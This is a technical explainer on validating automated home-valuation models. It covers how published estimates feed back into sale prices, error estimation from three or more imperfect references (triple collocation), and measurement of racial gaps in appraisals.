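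A model's influence on prices can benefit both buyers and sellers. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* (Fu and four others, 2025) models how sellers set prices and buyers make offers, fits the model to 4,027 homes in 140 Pittsburgh neighbourhoods, and compares the market with and without the Zestimate. The journal publisher's summary, INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), reports that the Zestimate raised sellers' profits by 4.36% and buyers' surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, by 5.94%. Miller's university summary, *Machine Learning Algorithm That Prices Properties’ Value Benefitted Market*, gives slightly lower figures of 4.2% and 5.4%.

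The benefit came mainly from sellers who felt surer of their home's value and waited for a buyer who really wanted it. These results depend on an economic model that treats the Zestimate as unbiased, leaves out bidding wars, and assumes that buyers consider one home at a time. But if sellers do hold out for more because an estimate exists, sale prices may rise even when the estimate is exactly right, and the validator would wrongly conclude that the estimate was too low.

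Companies that use algorithms to buy homes can influence prices more directly. *The Market Effects of Algorithms* (Raymond, 2025) examines how algorithmic prediction affects prices and who buys homes, using the shift from physical to digital housing records, which changed the cost of valuing homes by algorithm. When a model's owner buys a home, as Zillow did before it gave up that business at a loss, the sale price depends partly on the model's output, so the validator should leave those purchases out of the test.

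### How feedback hides error

Let V now be the market value a home would have if nobody had seen the model's estimate M. If the published estimate moves the sale price P a fraction b of the way towards itself, then

P = V + b(M − V) + noise

Subtracting P from M gives the error that the validator measures:

M − P = (M − V) − b(M − V) − noise

M − P = (1 − b)(M − V) − noise

If b is 0.3, the test measures only 70% of the model's real error. An estimate that is 10% too high appears to be 7% too high, because the buyer paid 3% more than they otherwise would have. A larger sample reduces the noise but doesn't remove the factor of 1 − b. If prices fully followed the model's estimates, b would be 1 and the measured error would be only noise, however wrong the estimates were.

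Noise has the opposite effect and increases the measured scatter. If the model's error and the noise each have a standard deviation of 10% and b is 0.3, the measured standard deviation is √(7² + 10²) = 12.2%, so the model looks worse than it is despite the feedback. A validator who corrects for the noise but not the feedback will get 7%, which is too low.

Feedback also gives a published model an unfair advantage over an unpublished one. Suppose the published model typically misses market value by 10% and an unpublished rival by 8%, and their errors are unrelated. The rival's estimate doesn't affect prices, but its measured error includes the 3% by which the published model raised or lowered them. With 10% noise, the rival's measured error is √(8² + 3² + 10²) = 13.2% and the published model's is 12.2%, so the validator would choose the published model even though it is less accurate.

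Feedback from a public model can still make a lender's private AVM appear more accurate than it is if the two models share errors. Suppose both undervalue a home by 8% because the county's record of its floor area is wrong, and b is 0.15 for the public estimate. The home then sells for 1.2% less than it should, and the private model appears to be only 6.8% too low.

Comparisons between neighbourhoods can also be wrong. If people rely more on estimates where home values are uncertain, as Yu found, b will be larger in those areas. A model might miss by 10% in an area where b is 0.1 and by 12% in an area where b is 0.3. Without noise, the measured errors would be 9% and 8.4%, so the model would look more accurate in the area where it is worse.

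### Does the distortion grow over time?

Each sale price can become training data for the next round of estimates, so an error could spread from one home to others. Fu and colleagues simulated this with 10,000 comparable homes and the effect sizes from their data. In one week of the simulation, they raised all the estimates by an average of 20%. List and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weeks.

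The error fades because each response is smaller than the change that caused it. If b were 0.15 and the next estimates came entirely from the new sale prices, a 20% error would shrink to 3% after one round and to less than 0.5% after two. Even if b were 0.7, the error would fall to 14%, then 9.8%, then 6.9%. Errors that affect only individual homes fade faster because they tend to cancel when the model averages over many sales.

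To check this against real prices, Fu and colleagues used the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. They took homes already for sale when the US declared a national emergency in March 2020, and measured how far sale prices rose or fell relative to list prices in each zip code, beyond what local characteristics could explain. If feedback preserved such shocks, the gaps between zip codes with positive and negative shocks should have lasted, but they disappeared within a few months. This is useful evidence, but the shocks came from buyers, and an error in the Zestimate algorithm that returned with every update might behave differently.

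Malik and Manzoor's model has a more worrying outcome, in which the algorithm becomes overconfident. They agree that errors in individual prices fade. But they assume that people rely more on an estimate when its reported error is low:

reliance = s² / (s² + m²)

Here s is the typical error of people's own valuations and m is the model's reported error. Reliance plays the same role as b, so greater reliance makes the reported error smaller, which increases reliance further.

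In their example, homes are worth about $1 million, people's own valuations typically miss by $10,000, and the model has a measured error of $20,000 before anyone sees its estimates. Once the company publishes them, reliance rises to 0.2. This reduces the measured error to $16,000, which raises reliance to 0.28. Reliance eventually settles at 0.5 and the measured error at $10,000, although the true error is still about $18,700. If the model's initial measured error had been less than twice people's own error, reliance would have risen to 1 and the measured error would have fallen to zero.

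Fu and colleagues keep b, the influence of the estimate, fixed at the level they measured, whereas Malik and Manzoor let it grow as the reported accuracy improves. Malik and Manzoor have some evidence for their assumption, since they found that reliance on the Zestimate varied with the width of the range Zillow displays around it.

But the full spiral does not seem to have happened. Malik and Manzoor cite older research in which people's valuations of homes were off by 5.3%, 14% or 16%. The Zestimate's errors have a standard deviation of roughly 10%, so if people's error is 14% or 16%, their model predicts complete reliance on the Zestimate, but they measured only 15% reliance. The Zestimate's reported error hasn't fallen sharply either. It was 7.7% at the time of listing in 2016 and 7.20% for off-market homes in August 2026. People may pay less attention to published error rates than the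 model assumes. Zillow may also correct its own overconfidence, which the model does not allow for. After an update in June 2021, the ranges it displayed became wider even though its average error fell.

A third model predicts that feedback makes prices rise without end. In *Modeling the Feedback of AI Price Estimations on Actual Market Values*, Silaghi, Alssadi and colleagues (2024) assume that every home sells for the estimate or the owner's valuation, whichever is higher. Overestimates therefore raise sale prices while underestimates have no effect, and the algorithm counts the higher prices as a rise in the market. The assumption is meant for a long seller's market but is too strong for the US market in general. In Zillow's 2016 data, 42% of homes sold for less than their Zestimate at the time of listing.

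### Measuring b

A company that changes its algorithm can measure b by running the old and new versions side by side for a while. For every home, it calculates how much the update changes the estimate. It then compares sales in which the parties saw only the old estimate with sales in which they saw only the new one.

Suppose an update raises the estimates for brick houses by 4% and leaves those for timber houses unchanged. Before the update, brick houses sell for 10% more than similar timber houses, and afterwards they sell for 10.6% more. The update raised this premium by 0.6 percentage points, so b is about 0.6 / 4 = 0.15. This calculation works only if nothing else changed the relative price of brick houses at the same time. The validator can test that assumption by pretending the update happened a few months earlier and checking that b comes out at about zero.

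A precise estimate of b requires many sales. If the update's changes to the estimates have a standard deviation of 4% and unexplained variation in prices is 10%, the validator needs about 5,000 sales before the update and 5,000 after it for a standard error of 0.05.

Withholding estimates at random gives stronger evidence. A website could calculate an estimate for every home but hide it for a random half of those about to go on the market. In each group, the validator fits a line that shows how much the sale price rises with the estimate, after controlling for the home's recorded characteristics. Let h be the slope where the website hid the estimate and d the slope where it displayed it. Prices rise with hidden estimates too, because both depend on the home's value, but displayed estimates also pull prices towards themselves:

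d = (1 − b)h + b

b = (d − h) / (1 − h)

If h is 0.60 and d is 0.66, b is 0.06 / 0.40 = 0.15. The homes with hidden estimates also test the model directly, since their own estimates create no feedback to correct for. Homes whose estimates are missing for other reasons can't be used as the comparison group, because owners and websites tend to remove estimates that look wrong.

Hiding the estimate for a single home does not remove all of the model's influence. Buyers and agents can still see the estimates for similar homes nearby, and those estimates may have affected what the similar homes sold for. Malik and Manzoor found that when a home's sale price was $10,000 higher, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rose by $2,000 or more. To measure this wider effect as well, the website would have to hide estimates across whole neighbourhoods chosen at random, and the test would need many neighbourhoods.

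Most validators can't run these experiments and will have to assume a range for b. The published results suggest 0.15 as a starting point for the Zestimate, with 0.7 as a pessimistic upper limit for its pre-listing estimates. If a published model appears to undervalue homes by 4% on average, dividing by 1 − b gives these results:

| Assumed b | Average undervaluation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% |
| 0.15 | 4.7% |
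| 0.3 | 5.7% |
| 0.7 | 13.3% |

For a private AVM that shares few errors with public estimates, the first row is the most realistic.

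## Estimating accuracy from several imperfect references

A lender can limit leakage and feedback by keeping its AVM private and storing every estimate before the owner lists the home. But it still has to compare the estimates with sale prices or appraisals, and each comparison mixes the model's error with the reference's. If every home in the test has both a sale price and an appraisal, and the errors in the estimate, price and appraisal are unrelated, the validator can work out the model's typical error without knowing any home's market value.

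### The three-source formula

As before, M = V + e_M, P = V + e_P and A = V + e_A, with errors now measured as percentages of market value. Subtracting one figure from another removes V. When two errors are unrelated, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so

Var(M − P) = Var(e_M) + Var(e_P)

Var(M − A) = Var(e_M) + Var(e_A)

Var(A − P) = Var(e_A) + Var(e_P)

The validator can calculate the left-hand sides from the data, which leaves three equations with three unknowns. Adding the two equations that contain the model and subtracting the other one gives 2 Var(e_M), so

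Var(e_M) = [Var(M − P) + Var(M − A) − Var(A − P)] / 2

Suppose the errors have standard deviations of 8% for the model, 7% for prices and 6% for appraisals. Their variances are 64, 49 and 36. The validator doesn't know these numbers but finds that the differences have variances of 113 between the model and prices, 100 between the model and appraisals, and 85 between prices and appraisals. The formula gives the model's error variance as (113 + 100 − 85) / 2 = 64, which is a standard deviation of 8%. Rearranged for prices and appraisals, it gives 49 and 36. A test against prices alone would have put the model's error at √113 = 10.6%.

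The formula works because it equals the covariance of M − P and M − A, which measures how much the two gaps move together. If the model values a home 10% too high, that error enters both gaps, whereas a buyer who overpays changes only the gap with the price.

Outliers therefore matter most when they come from the model. If a typing error in the floor area makes the model's valuation 200% too high on one home in 1,000, the model's variance rises by 40 and its apparent error rises from 8% to 10.2%. A sale within a family at a tenth of the home's value usually changes the model's variance by only about 1. The validator should check every home where the model's valuation is far from both references, and report large errors separately.

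If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the model's error would run from about 7.5% to 8.5% with 1,000 homes, and from 6.3% to 9.4% with 100. *KLTS* (2019) gives a more rigorous way to calculate such intervals.

Several fields arrived at this method separately. Grubbs published the statistical model behind it in 1948 for comparing measuring instruments, according to *On Testing Statistics for Comparing Several Measuring Devices* (Labra, Lachos and Bolfarine, 2002). Gray and Allan applied the formula to atomic clocks in 1974, where it became known as the three-cornered hat, and *SimpleClock* (Lau, Pollarolo and Mena-Parra, 2026) still uses it to test clocks for telescopes. Meteorologists use a closely related method called triple collocation. *Triple collocation* (Vogelzang and Stoffelen) traces it to Stoffelen's 1998 work on satellite measurements of wind, which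 used ocean buoys and a weather model as the other two sources. The paper suggests that few researchers adopted the method at first because it needs three independent systems.

Triple collocation also checks calibration, meaning whether a source rises one-for-one with the true value. Stoffelen notes that two noisy systems are not enough to determine both calibration and random error, but three are enough to calibrate two of them relative to the third. AVMs may need this check because a model can pull its estimates for unusual homes towards the local average. Suppose M = a + bV + e_M, while prices and appraisals rise one-for-one with value. If the errors are unrelated, b = Cov(M, A) / Cov(P, A) across the homes in the test. A model with b = 0.9 values a home worth 40% more than average at only 36% more, and the developer can correct this by rescaling the estimates.

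### When two sources share errors

If the errors are related, the formula returns

Var(e_M) − Cov(e_M, e_P) − Cov(e_M, e_A) + Cov(e_A, e_P)

Each covariance is zero when the two errors are unrelated and positive when they tend to go in the same direction. In the table, the true errors stay at 8%, 7% and 6%, and only the covariances change.

| | Unrelated errors | Appraisers lean towards the price (covariance 30) | Model has seen the list price (covariance 35 with the price) |
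|---|---|---|---|
| Var(M − P) | 113 | 113 | 43 |
| Var(M − A) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Var(A − P) | 85 | 25 | 85 |
| Apparent error of the model | 8.0% | 9.7% | 5.4% |
| Apparent error of prices | 7.0% | 4.4% | 3.7% |
| Apparent error of appraisals | 6.0% | 2.4% | 8.4% |

Sources that share errors agree with each other more often, which makes them look more accurate than they are and makes a source without those errors look less accurate. For example, if a valuation model has seen the list price, the appraisals can appear to be less accurate than both the model and the list price even when they are the most accurate of the three.

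A covariance of 30 is plausible for appraisers who know the contract price. If an appraiser's blind estimates typically miss by 10.8% and the appraiser averages them with the price, giving the price 61% of the weight, the final appraisals typically miss by 6% and their errors have a covariance of 30 with the errors in prices. This is only a rough guide, because real appraisers mostly raise low values rather than averaging.

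The formula is more accurate when the sources share less error. In *Evaluating two methods of estimating error variances using simulated data sets*, Rieckh and Anthes (2018) added known errors to 1,460 humidity profiles and applied the formula. When two of the sources had errors with a correlation of about 0.2, the formula understated the standard deviations of those errors by 9% and 12% and overstated the third source's by 8%. At a correlation of about 0.45, the estimates were off by 18%, 37% and 15%. The correlation between appraisals and prices in the table is 0.71.

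The formula sometimes gives a negative variance, which is impossible. If appraisers lean towards the price and the model was also given the list price, the model's apparent error is 7.7%, which is nearly right only because the two distortions almost cancel, but the variance for prices comes out at −16. Small samples can also produce negative values, especially for a source whose real error is close to zero. *Noise Parameter Identification in Ensemble of Atomic Clocks* (2026) describes a debate over negative values in clock tests, in which some researchers blamed too few measurements and others concluded that the clocks' errors must be correlated.

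Positive variances don't prove that the errors are unrelated. If the model's errors and the appraisals' errors in this example also have a covariance of 20, the variance for prices rises to +4, the model's apparent error falls to 6.2%, and the validator sees no sign of the problem in the output.

### Adding a fourth source

With three references, the validator can estimate the model's error from each pair and see whether the results agree. Anthes and Rieckh (2018) did this in *Estimating observation and model error variances using multiple data sets* for weather balloons, satellite measurements and two weather models at four sites in the Pacific. The estimates were similar whichever sources they combined, and they concluded that correlations between errors were small.

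For homes, the fourth source could be the owner's own valuation. The Federal Reserve (2018) linked owners' valuations from a 2014 Census survey to AVM estimates and sale prices for the same homes. If the owners' errors were unrelated to all the others, the earlier examples would give these apparent errors for the model:

| References used | Unrelated errors | Appraisers lean towards the price | Model has seen the list price |
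|---|---|---|---|
| Price and appraisal | 8.0% | 9.7% | 5.4% |
| Price and owner | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.4% |
| Appraisal and owner | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

If only the combination of price and appraisal gives a high figure, those two probably share errors. If both combinations that include the price give a low figure, the likely problem is between the model and the price. Owners can be a poor fourth source because they may have looked up a published estimate, and their opinions may influence the asking price. With four sources, the errors have four variances and six covariances, but the data provide only six difference variances to estimate these ten unknowns, so agreement between the rows can't completely rule out shared error.

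Researchers disagree about how strict to be when one source uses another as an input. Anthes and Rieckh kept both weather models in their study, even though the models took in balloon data, because so many other observations also went into them. One of the models began using the satellite data on 1 May 2007, and its correlation with those data hardly changed between the two months before and the two months after. A validator could run the same before-and-after comparison when an AVM vendor adds list prices as an input.

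Vandal, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields*, were more cautious. They used triple collocation to compare a deep-learning model that estimates wind from satellite images with weather balloons and the US weather agency's own satellite winds. They judged that ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather, was not statistically independent of the balloons and the agency's winds because it uses data from both. In this test, their model was 0.5 metres per second more accurate than the agency's winds in the water vapour bands, but less accurate in a long-wave infrared band. But they had fine-tuned the model on balloon data from other months, so it may have learned some of the balloons' recurring errors. An AVM trained on appraisals has the same problem, even if it is tested on new appraisals.

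The stricter approach is safer for housing because an appraiser who has read the contract has seen one especially influential number, the contract price, whereas a weather model blends many observations.

### Comparing two models

A lender that only wants to know which of two AVMs is better needs weaker assumptions, because the reference's noise normally cancels from the difference in mean squared error. To see when it doesn't, let M₁ and M₂ be the two estimates for the same home, with errors e₁ and e₂, and let R be any reference, with error e_R. Then

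(M₁ − R)² − (M₂ − R)² = e₁² − e₂² − 2e_R(M₁ − M₂)

The last term averages to zero unless the reference's error is correlated with the difference between the two models' estimates.

Noise in the prices still makes the comparison less precise. Suppose one model's error is 8% and its rival's is 9%, so their mean squared errors against prices are 113 and 130. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the validator needs about 700 sales for the difference of 17 to be twice its standard error. If prices had no noise, about 300 sales would be enough.

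Shared error distorts the comparison only if one model has more of it than the other. If both models' errors have a covariance of 20 with the error in the price, both mean squared errors fall by 40 and the difference is still 17. If only the rival's errors have that covariance, its mean squared error falls to 90 and the lender picks the worse model.

Bias in the reference can have the same effect. Suppose two models have equally scattered errors, but one is right on average and the other is 2% too high. If sale prices are also 2% too high, the biased model gets the lower mean squared error, 113 against 117. Nagata and Oya raise this problem for share prices in *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic* (2012). Researchers in that field usually assume the reference is unbiased but can't check.

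This cancellation also helps with human ratings. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) tested whether adjusting reviewers' scores at a machine learning conference, using authors' rankings of their own papers, made the scores more accurate. For each of 2,530 papers, the researchers compared one randomly chosen review score, with and without the adjustment, to the average of the remaining scores. That average is a noisy measure of quality, but its noise is the same for both versions. If reviewers share a prejudice, such as a dislike of a certain topic, the raw score will probably agree with the other reviewers more than it should, and the test will be biased against the adjustment.

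The choice of error measure also affects which forecast ranks best. In *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, Patton (2007) studied forecasts of how much a share price will vary, which nobody can observe even afterwards. Analysts often use the square of the day's return as the reference, which is right on average but very noisy. Patton proved that mean squared error still ranks the forecasts correctly, while several other common measures do not. With this reference, average absolute error favours forecasts that are less than half the true variance, and one measure of proportional error favours forecasts about three times too high.

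House prices are much less noisy, but a lopsided distribution can mislead a validator in the same way. Suppose 80% of a group of similar homes sell for $390,000 and 20% for $440,000, so the average price is $400,000. A model that values every home at $400,000 has an average absolute error of $16,000, while one that values them all at $390,000 has an average absolute error of only $10,000. The $400,000 model has the lower average squared error, however. Which model is better depends on whether the target is the expected price ($400,000) or the most probable price ($390,000).

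Squaring the usual percentage error creates a different problem because the formula divides by the reference. With 10% noise in prices, a model that is about 2% too low on every home scores better than one that matches the expected price exactly. The validator can avoid this by dividing the dollar error by a figure fixed before the sale, such as last year's tax value. *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions* (Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark, 2020) showed that even two measures that are robust to noise can rank the same pair of models in opposite orders, so it is best to choose the measure before seeing the results.

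### Bias that every source shares

Variances don't include average error, so the validator has to look at bias separately. Let b_M, b_P and b_A be the average errors of the model, prices and appraisals. The validator can estimate only the differences between these errors from the data, such as b_M − b_P, because adding 5 percentage points to all three leaves every difference unchanged.

Labra and colleagues get around this by assuming that one instrument is unbiased. In their example, six instruments measured the density of 43 uranium fuel pellets, and the researchers took one of them as the standard. Its readings averaged about 4.4, and two other instruments read about 0.32 higher. If the researchers had chosen one of those two instead, the first would have appeared to read too low, and the measurements alone can't show which choice is right.

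Some versions of the formula use mean squared differences instead of variances, so that bias counts as error. Rieckh and Anthes give an expression for how bias affects the estimate, which simplifies to (b_M − b_P)(b_M − b_A) for the model. The formula correctly adds 25 if the model is 5% too low and the references are unbiased, but it adds nothing if all three are 5% too low.

This matters for a lender that wants to know a home's long-term value. If a boom has pushed prices across the market 15% above long-term values, sale prices, appraisals and AVM estimates may all be about 15% too high, and the formula will still return 8%.

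Errors that vary from home to home can disappear from the estimate in the same way. Suppose some homes have a defect that no database records and neither the buyer nor the appraiser noticed. If the resulting errors account for 25 of the model's total error variance of 64, and affect the price and appraisal equally, the formula gives a variance of 39, which is a standard deviation of 6.2% instead of the correct 8%.

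For an AI system that grades essays, the three sources could be the system's scores and those of two raters who work separately. If both raters favour long essays and the system doesn't, the formula makes the system look worse than it is. If the system favours long essays as much as the raters do, the formula misses that part of its error. Yes-or-no labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", need other methods because their errors depend on the true answer.

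### Choosing sources and reporting a range

The best references come from people who had different information and different reasons to be wrong. A blind appraisal made before the listing and a later sale price fit this description fairly well, but an appraisal and a contract price from the same lender's file do not.

Making sources more independent can also make them less accurate. Lau and colleagues tested three clocks that all rely on navigation satellites, so errors in the satellite data could cancel when they compared the clocks. In some tests they reduced the overlap between two clocks' satellites to below about 50%, but this left each of the two with fewer satellites and worse performance. Someone who trains two AVMs on separate halves of the sales data would face the same trade-off.

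Combining references helps most when their errors are unrelated. Kain and Quigley (1975), in *Estimation of Value for Owner-Occupied Dwelling Units*, had no single satisfactory measure of market value for all the homes in their study, so they merged several overlapping ones, including owners' estimates. If price is typically off by 7% and appraisal by 6%, and the errors are unrelated, the best weighted average of the two is typically off by 4.6%. If the errors have a covariance of 30, the best average is off by 5.9%, hardly better than the appraisal alone.

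A few hundred blind appraisals can replace the most doubtful assumption. If the appraisals typically miss by 12% and the model's true error is 8%, 300 homes with both a blind appraisal and a sale price would give a 95% confidence interval of about 6.7% to 9.1% for the model's error. This estimate still assumes that the blind appraiser and the model don't rely on the same faulty records.

A lender without blind appraisals has to decide how much shared error is plausible. Suppose it finds difference variances of 113, 100 and 25, as in the example where appraisers lean towards the price. The formula says 9.7%. But a perfect model would produce the same three numbers if prices typically missed by 10.6%, appraisals by 10%, and their errors had a covariance of 94. The data can't exclude this, so the lender needs outside evidence to set limits:

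| Covariance | Case with the lowest model error | Case with the highest model error |
|---|---|---|
| Appraisal and price | 35 | 15 |
| Model and price | 0 | 10 |
| Model and appraisal | 0 | 5 |
| Model's error variance | 59 | 94 |
| Model's error | 7.7% | 9.7% |

The range of 15 to 35 for the covariance of appraisal and price assumes that prices typically miss by 7% and that appraisers give the contract price between 30% and 70% of the weight. The upper limit of 10 for model and price is roughly what feedback of b = 0.15 would produce. The limit of 5 for model and appraisal allows for some mistakes in property records that affect both. To correct the formula's result, the lender subtracts the covariance of appraisal and price and adds the other two, so the highest corrected result is 94 − 15 + 10 + 5 = 94.

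With 1,000 homes, sampling error widens the range to between about 7.1% and 10.1%. If the lender can accept errors of up to 12%, it doesn't need to narrow the range further. If its limit is 8%, the result is inconclusive, and blind appraisals are a better use of the money than more sales from the same files.

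## Testing for group bias when the reference may be biased

A model that typically misses market value by 8% may still undervalue some groups' homes, for example by valuing Black owners' homes 3% too low on average and white owners' homes correctly. Such a difference in average error is a group gap. Lenders have to look for these gaps because the US rule on AVMs requires compliance with nondiscrimination laws. A reference that is 5% too high for everyone doesn't change the measured gap, because the error cancels when the validator subtracts one group's average from the other's. But a reference that is 2% too high for only one group can create a false gap or hide a real one.

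### Three parts of a gap

An appraisal's error relative to market value is the sum of three differences:

log(A/V) = log(A/M) + log(M/P) + log(P/V)

The log of a ratio is close to the percentage difference when the difference is small. Suppose the house that sold for $400,000 had a market value of $385,000. In logs, the $404,000 appraisal is 6.1% above the AVM's $380,000, the AVM's estimate is 5.1% below the price, and the price is 3.8% above market value. The appraisal is therefore 6.1 − 5.1 + 3.8 = 4.8% too high.

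Taking the average for Black owners and subtracting the average for white owners gives the same equation for gaps:

gap in A/V = gap in A/M + gap in M/P + gap in P/V

A negative gap in A/V means appraisers value Black owners' homes lower, relative to market value, than white owners' homes. Studies of refinancing usually measure the gap in A/M, and tests of AVMs against sales measure the gap in M/P. Studies of purchase appraisals measure the gap in A/P, which is the sum of those two. Nobody observes the gap in P/V, so every study has to assume something about it.

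### Refinance appraisals compared with an AVM

*Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Valuation?* (Ambrose, Conklin and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 220,000 homes that owners refinanced between 2000 and 2007 through New Century, a subprime lender. The loan files contain the owner's race and the appraiser's name, and the researchers used the name to infer the appraiser's race. They chose refinancing because the appraiser usually meets the owner and has no contract price to aim for. Their reference was a commercial AVM.

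Without controls, appraisals looked higher for Black owners, averaging 112% of the AVM's estimate compared with 109% for white owners. The difference reversed when the researchers compared homes in the same ZIP code. With further controls for the year, property type and appraiser, appraisals relative to the AVM were 0.9 percentage points lower for Black owners than for white owners, and 0.7 points lower for Hispanic owners. For a Black owner of an average home, that is about $2,300 on an appraisal of $278,000.

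The AVM itself could be biased, so Ambrose and colleagues also compared its estimates with prices in New Century's purchase loans. Relative to the AVM, Black buyers paid 1.8% more than white buyers. Either the AVM undervalued the homes that Black buyers chose, or Black buyers paid more for equivalent homes. The two explanations have different implications for the refinance appraisals (all figures in percentage points):

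| Explanation | Gap in A/M | Gap in M/P | Gap in P/V | Gap in A/V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVM is too low for Black buyers' homes | −0.9 | −1.7 | 0 | −2.6 |
| Black buyers pay more | −0.9 | −1.7 | +1.7 | −0.9 |

In their March 2022 draft, Ambrose and colleagues said they couldn't tell which explanation was right and treated the two results as bounds. The second explanation is plausible because Bayer and colleagues found that Black buyers paid a premium of about 2%.

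The September 2022 version of *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Valuation?* adopts the first explanation. It assumes that the purchase price is the true market value, corrects the AVM to match it, and compares the refinance appraisals with the corrected figure. The gap grows to 3.6 points for Black owners, 2.0 for Hispanic owners and 1.0 for Asian owners.

### Why the correction adds so much

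In the September draft, the AVM's estimates were about 2% too low for Black buyers relative to prices. Adding 2.0 to 0.9 gives 2.9 points, not 3.6. The rest probably comes from the form of the correction. Ambrose and colleagues fitted an equation to 136,916 purchases and used it to predict a price P̂ for each refinanced home:

log P̂ = 0.626 × log M + 0.020 (if the owner is Black) + other terms

The other terms include the ZIP code, year and type of property. Because the coefficient on log M is 0.626, a home with an AVM estimate 10% below others in its ZIP code gets a predicted price only about 6% below theirs. If the appraiser agrees with the AVM, the appraisal looks about 4% too low.

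A coefficient below 1 makes sense for predicting the price of a single home, since an unusually low estimate is often partly a mistake. But such mistakes largely average out over thousands of homes, so the equation can overcorrect a real difference between two groups. If Black owners' homes were on average 2% cheaper than white owners' homes in the same ZIP code, the overcorrection alone would add about 0.7 points to the gap. Ambrose and colleagues tried letting the coefficient differ by race and adding the owner's income, but the correction still widened the gap. The simplest check would be to set the coefficient to 1, which neither change does.

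The correction also takes a difference between buyers and applies it to owners. Suppose a Black buyer pays $408,000 for a home worth $400,000 and refinances a year later in a flat market. An accurate appraisal would be $400,000, but it will look 2% too low if the corrected AVM predicts $408,000. Removing a 2% premium from the 3.6-point gap leaves 1.6 points.

Records of sellers' race would help separate the two explanations. If the AVM misses something valuable about Black owners' homes, its estimates should also be too low when those owners sell, regardless of who buys. If the cause is a premium that Black buyers pay, the difference should depend on the buyer's race. This check assumes that the seller's race does not itself affect the price.

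Correcting the AVM doesn't account for features that only the appraiser can see. Oswald's discussion notes on the study, *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Valuation?*, point out that less affluent owners may find it harder to pay for a new roof or better insulation. An appraiser who notices the old roof will give a lower value than the AVM does, and the gap will look like bias. Controlling for the individual appraiser doesn't help, because any appraiser would notice the roof. Conversely, if one group's homes are better than the records suggest, the gap in A/M understates the bias against that group.

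### How the conclusion changed

The study's conclusion changed considerably between its first draft and publication:

| Version | Result for Black owners |
|---|---|
| 2021 draft | No large, systematic difference from white owners |
| March 2022 draft | 0.9 points lower, or up to 2.6 if the AVM is biased |
| September 2022 draft | 3.6 points lower after correcting the AVM |
| Published version | 4.2 points lower from white appraisers, 4.1 from Black appraisers |

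According to the 2021 abstract, racial bias in refinance appraisals was either uncommon or had a fairly small effect on average. Public Citizen, a consumer group, reproduced the abstract in a blog post under a stronger headline, *Study finds borrower race does not affect appraiser valuation*.

Ambrose and colleagues explain the first change in a footnote to the September draft. The first version covered only Black and white owners and appraisers, and its method of inferring race from names had probably classified too many appraisers as minorities. They switched to another method and included all the appraisers. The later jump in the uncorrected gap, from 0.9 points in both 2022 drafts to 3.6, happened only because the reference changed.

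The researchers' summary of the published version, *Do Appraiser and Borrower Race Affect Mortgage Collateral Valuation?*, describes a two-stage correction for qualities that an AVM could overlook or misvalue. It reports gaps of 1.8 to 4.2 points across minority groups. For an average home, the gap for a Black owner with a white appraiser is about $11,200, which would reduce the cash from a typical refinancing by about $8,740.

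The published abstract describes the undervaluation as widespread rather than limited to a few appraisers. A biased reference would also produce a widespread gap, because it shifts every appraiser's results in the same direction. Before the correction, Ambrose and colleagues tested 7,922 appraisers individually. About 1.8% gave minority owners significantly lower values than white owners and 2.4% gave them significantly higher ones, roughly what chance would produce. After the correction and with more controls, the typical appraiser's gap for Black owners was about −4 points.

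The comparison between white and Black appraisers is more reliable because a bias in the reference affects both and largely cancels. In the September draft, correcting the reference AVM raised Black owners' gap from 0.8 to 3.8 points with white appraisers and from 0.6 to 3.4 points with Black appraisers, but the difference between the two groups of appraisers stayed small and statistically insignificant. Black appraisers handled only about 2,000 of the Black owners' homes, so a difference of around a point in either direction is still possible. These results are evidence against the idea that only white appraisers undervalue Black owners' homes, but they don't show whether all appraisers do.

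In *Another Appraiser Bias Academic Paper*, a post on an industry forum, the appraiser Non Sequitur objects to using data from before the 2008 financial crisis. Ambrose and colleagues think the looser regulation of that period makes bias easier to detect. That difference in regulation is also a good reason not to assume that appraisers undervalue homes by 4.2% today.

### Studies with other references

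Other researchers have measured group gaps on more recent loans. Freddie Mac (2021) and Jackson looked at low appraisals in home purchases, as did *Home Purchase Appraisals in Minority Neighborhoods* (Grodzicki, Cannon and colleagues, 2024), a study from the housing regulator FHFA. *Appraising the Appraisal* (Williamson and Palim, 2022), a Fannie Mae study, compared refinance appraisals with estimates from two of the company's AVMs. *The Male and Female Gap in Home Appraisals* (Bosshardt, Kedia and Zhang, 2025) compared refinance appraisals for single women with those for single men, without an outside reference.

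| Study | Appraisals | Reference | Finding | Assumption needed to call it bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freddie Mac (2021) | Purchases, 2015–2020 | Contract price | More low appraisals in Black and Latino neighbourhoods | Buyers there don't overpay more than buyers elsewhere |
| Jackson | Purchases, 2018–2020 | Contract price minus concessions | Low appraisals 1.7 points more common in majority-minority neighbourhoods | The same, after controls for income, age and type of loan |
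| Grodzicki and colleagues | 7.5 million purchases, 2015–2019 | Contract price | Low appraisals 13% to 23% more common in majority-Black neighbourhoods than in those with no Black residents | The same, after detailed controls |
| Williamson and Palim | 1.8 million refinancings, 2019–2020 | Two AVMs | Median appraisal slightly below the AVM for Black owners and slightly above it for white owners | The AVMs lean equally for both groups |
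| Bosshardt and colleagues | 24 million refinancings, 2013–2024 | Single men's homes in the same area and quarter | Single women's homes appraised 2.4% lower | The homes are equally valuable after controls |

The three purchase studies share a weakness. If buyers in some neighbourhoods pay more than market value, accurate appraisals will fall below the contract price more often there. Grodzicki and colleagues publish enough detail to estimate roughly how large this overpayment would have to be to explain the differences. About 10% of low appraisals were less than 1% below the contract price, and about 25% were less than 1.8% below it. If buyers in majority-Black neighbourhoods overpaid by about 1.1% relative to buyers elsewhere, correcting the prices would remove roughly 12% of the low appraisals there and eliminate the 13% difference. An overpayment of about 1.5% would eliminate the 23%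 difference. The true thresholds are probably somewhat higher, because low appraisals in these neighbourhoods also tended to be further below the price.

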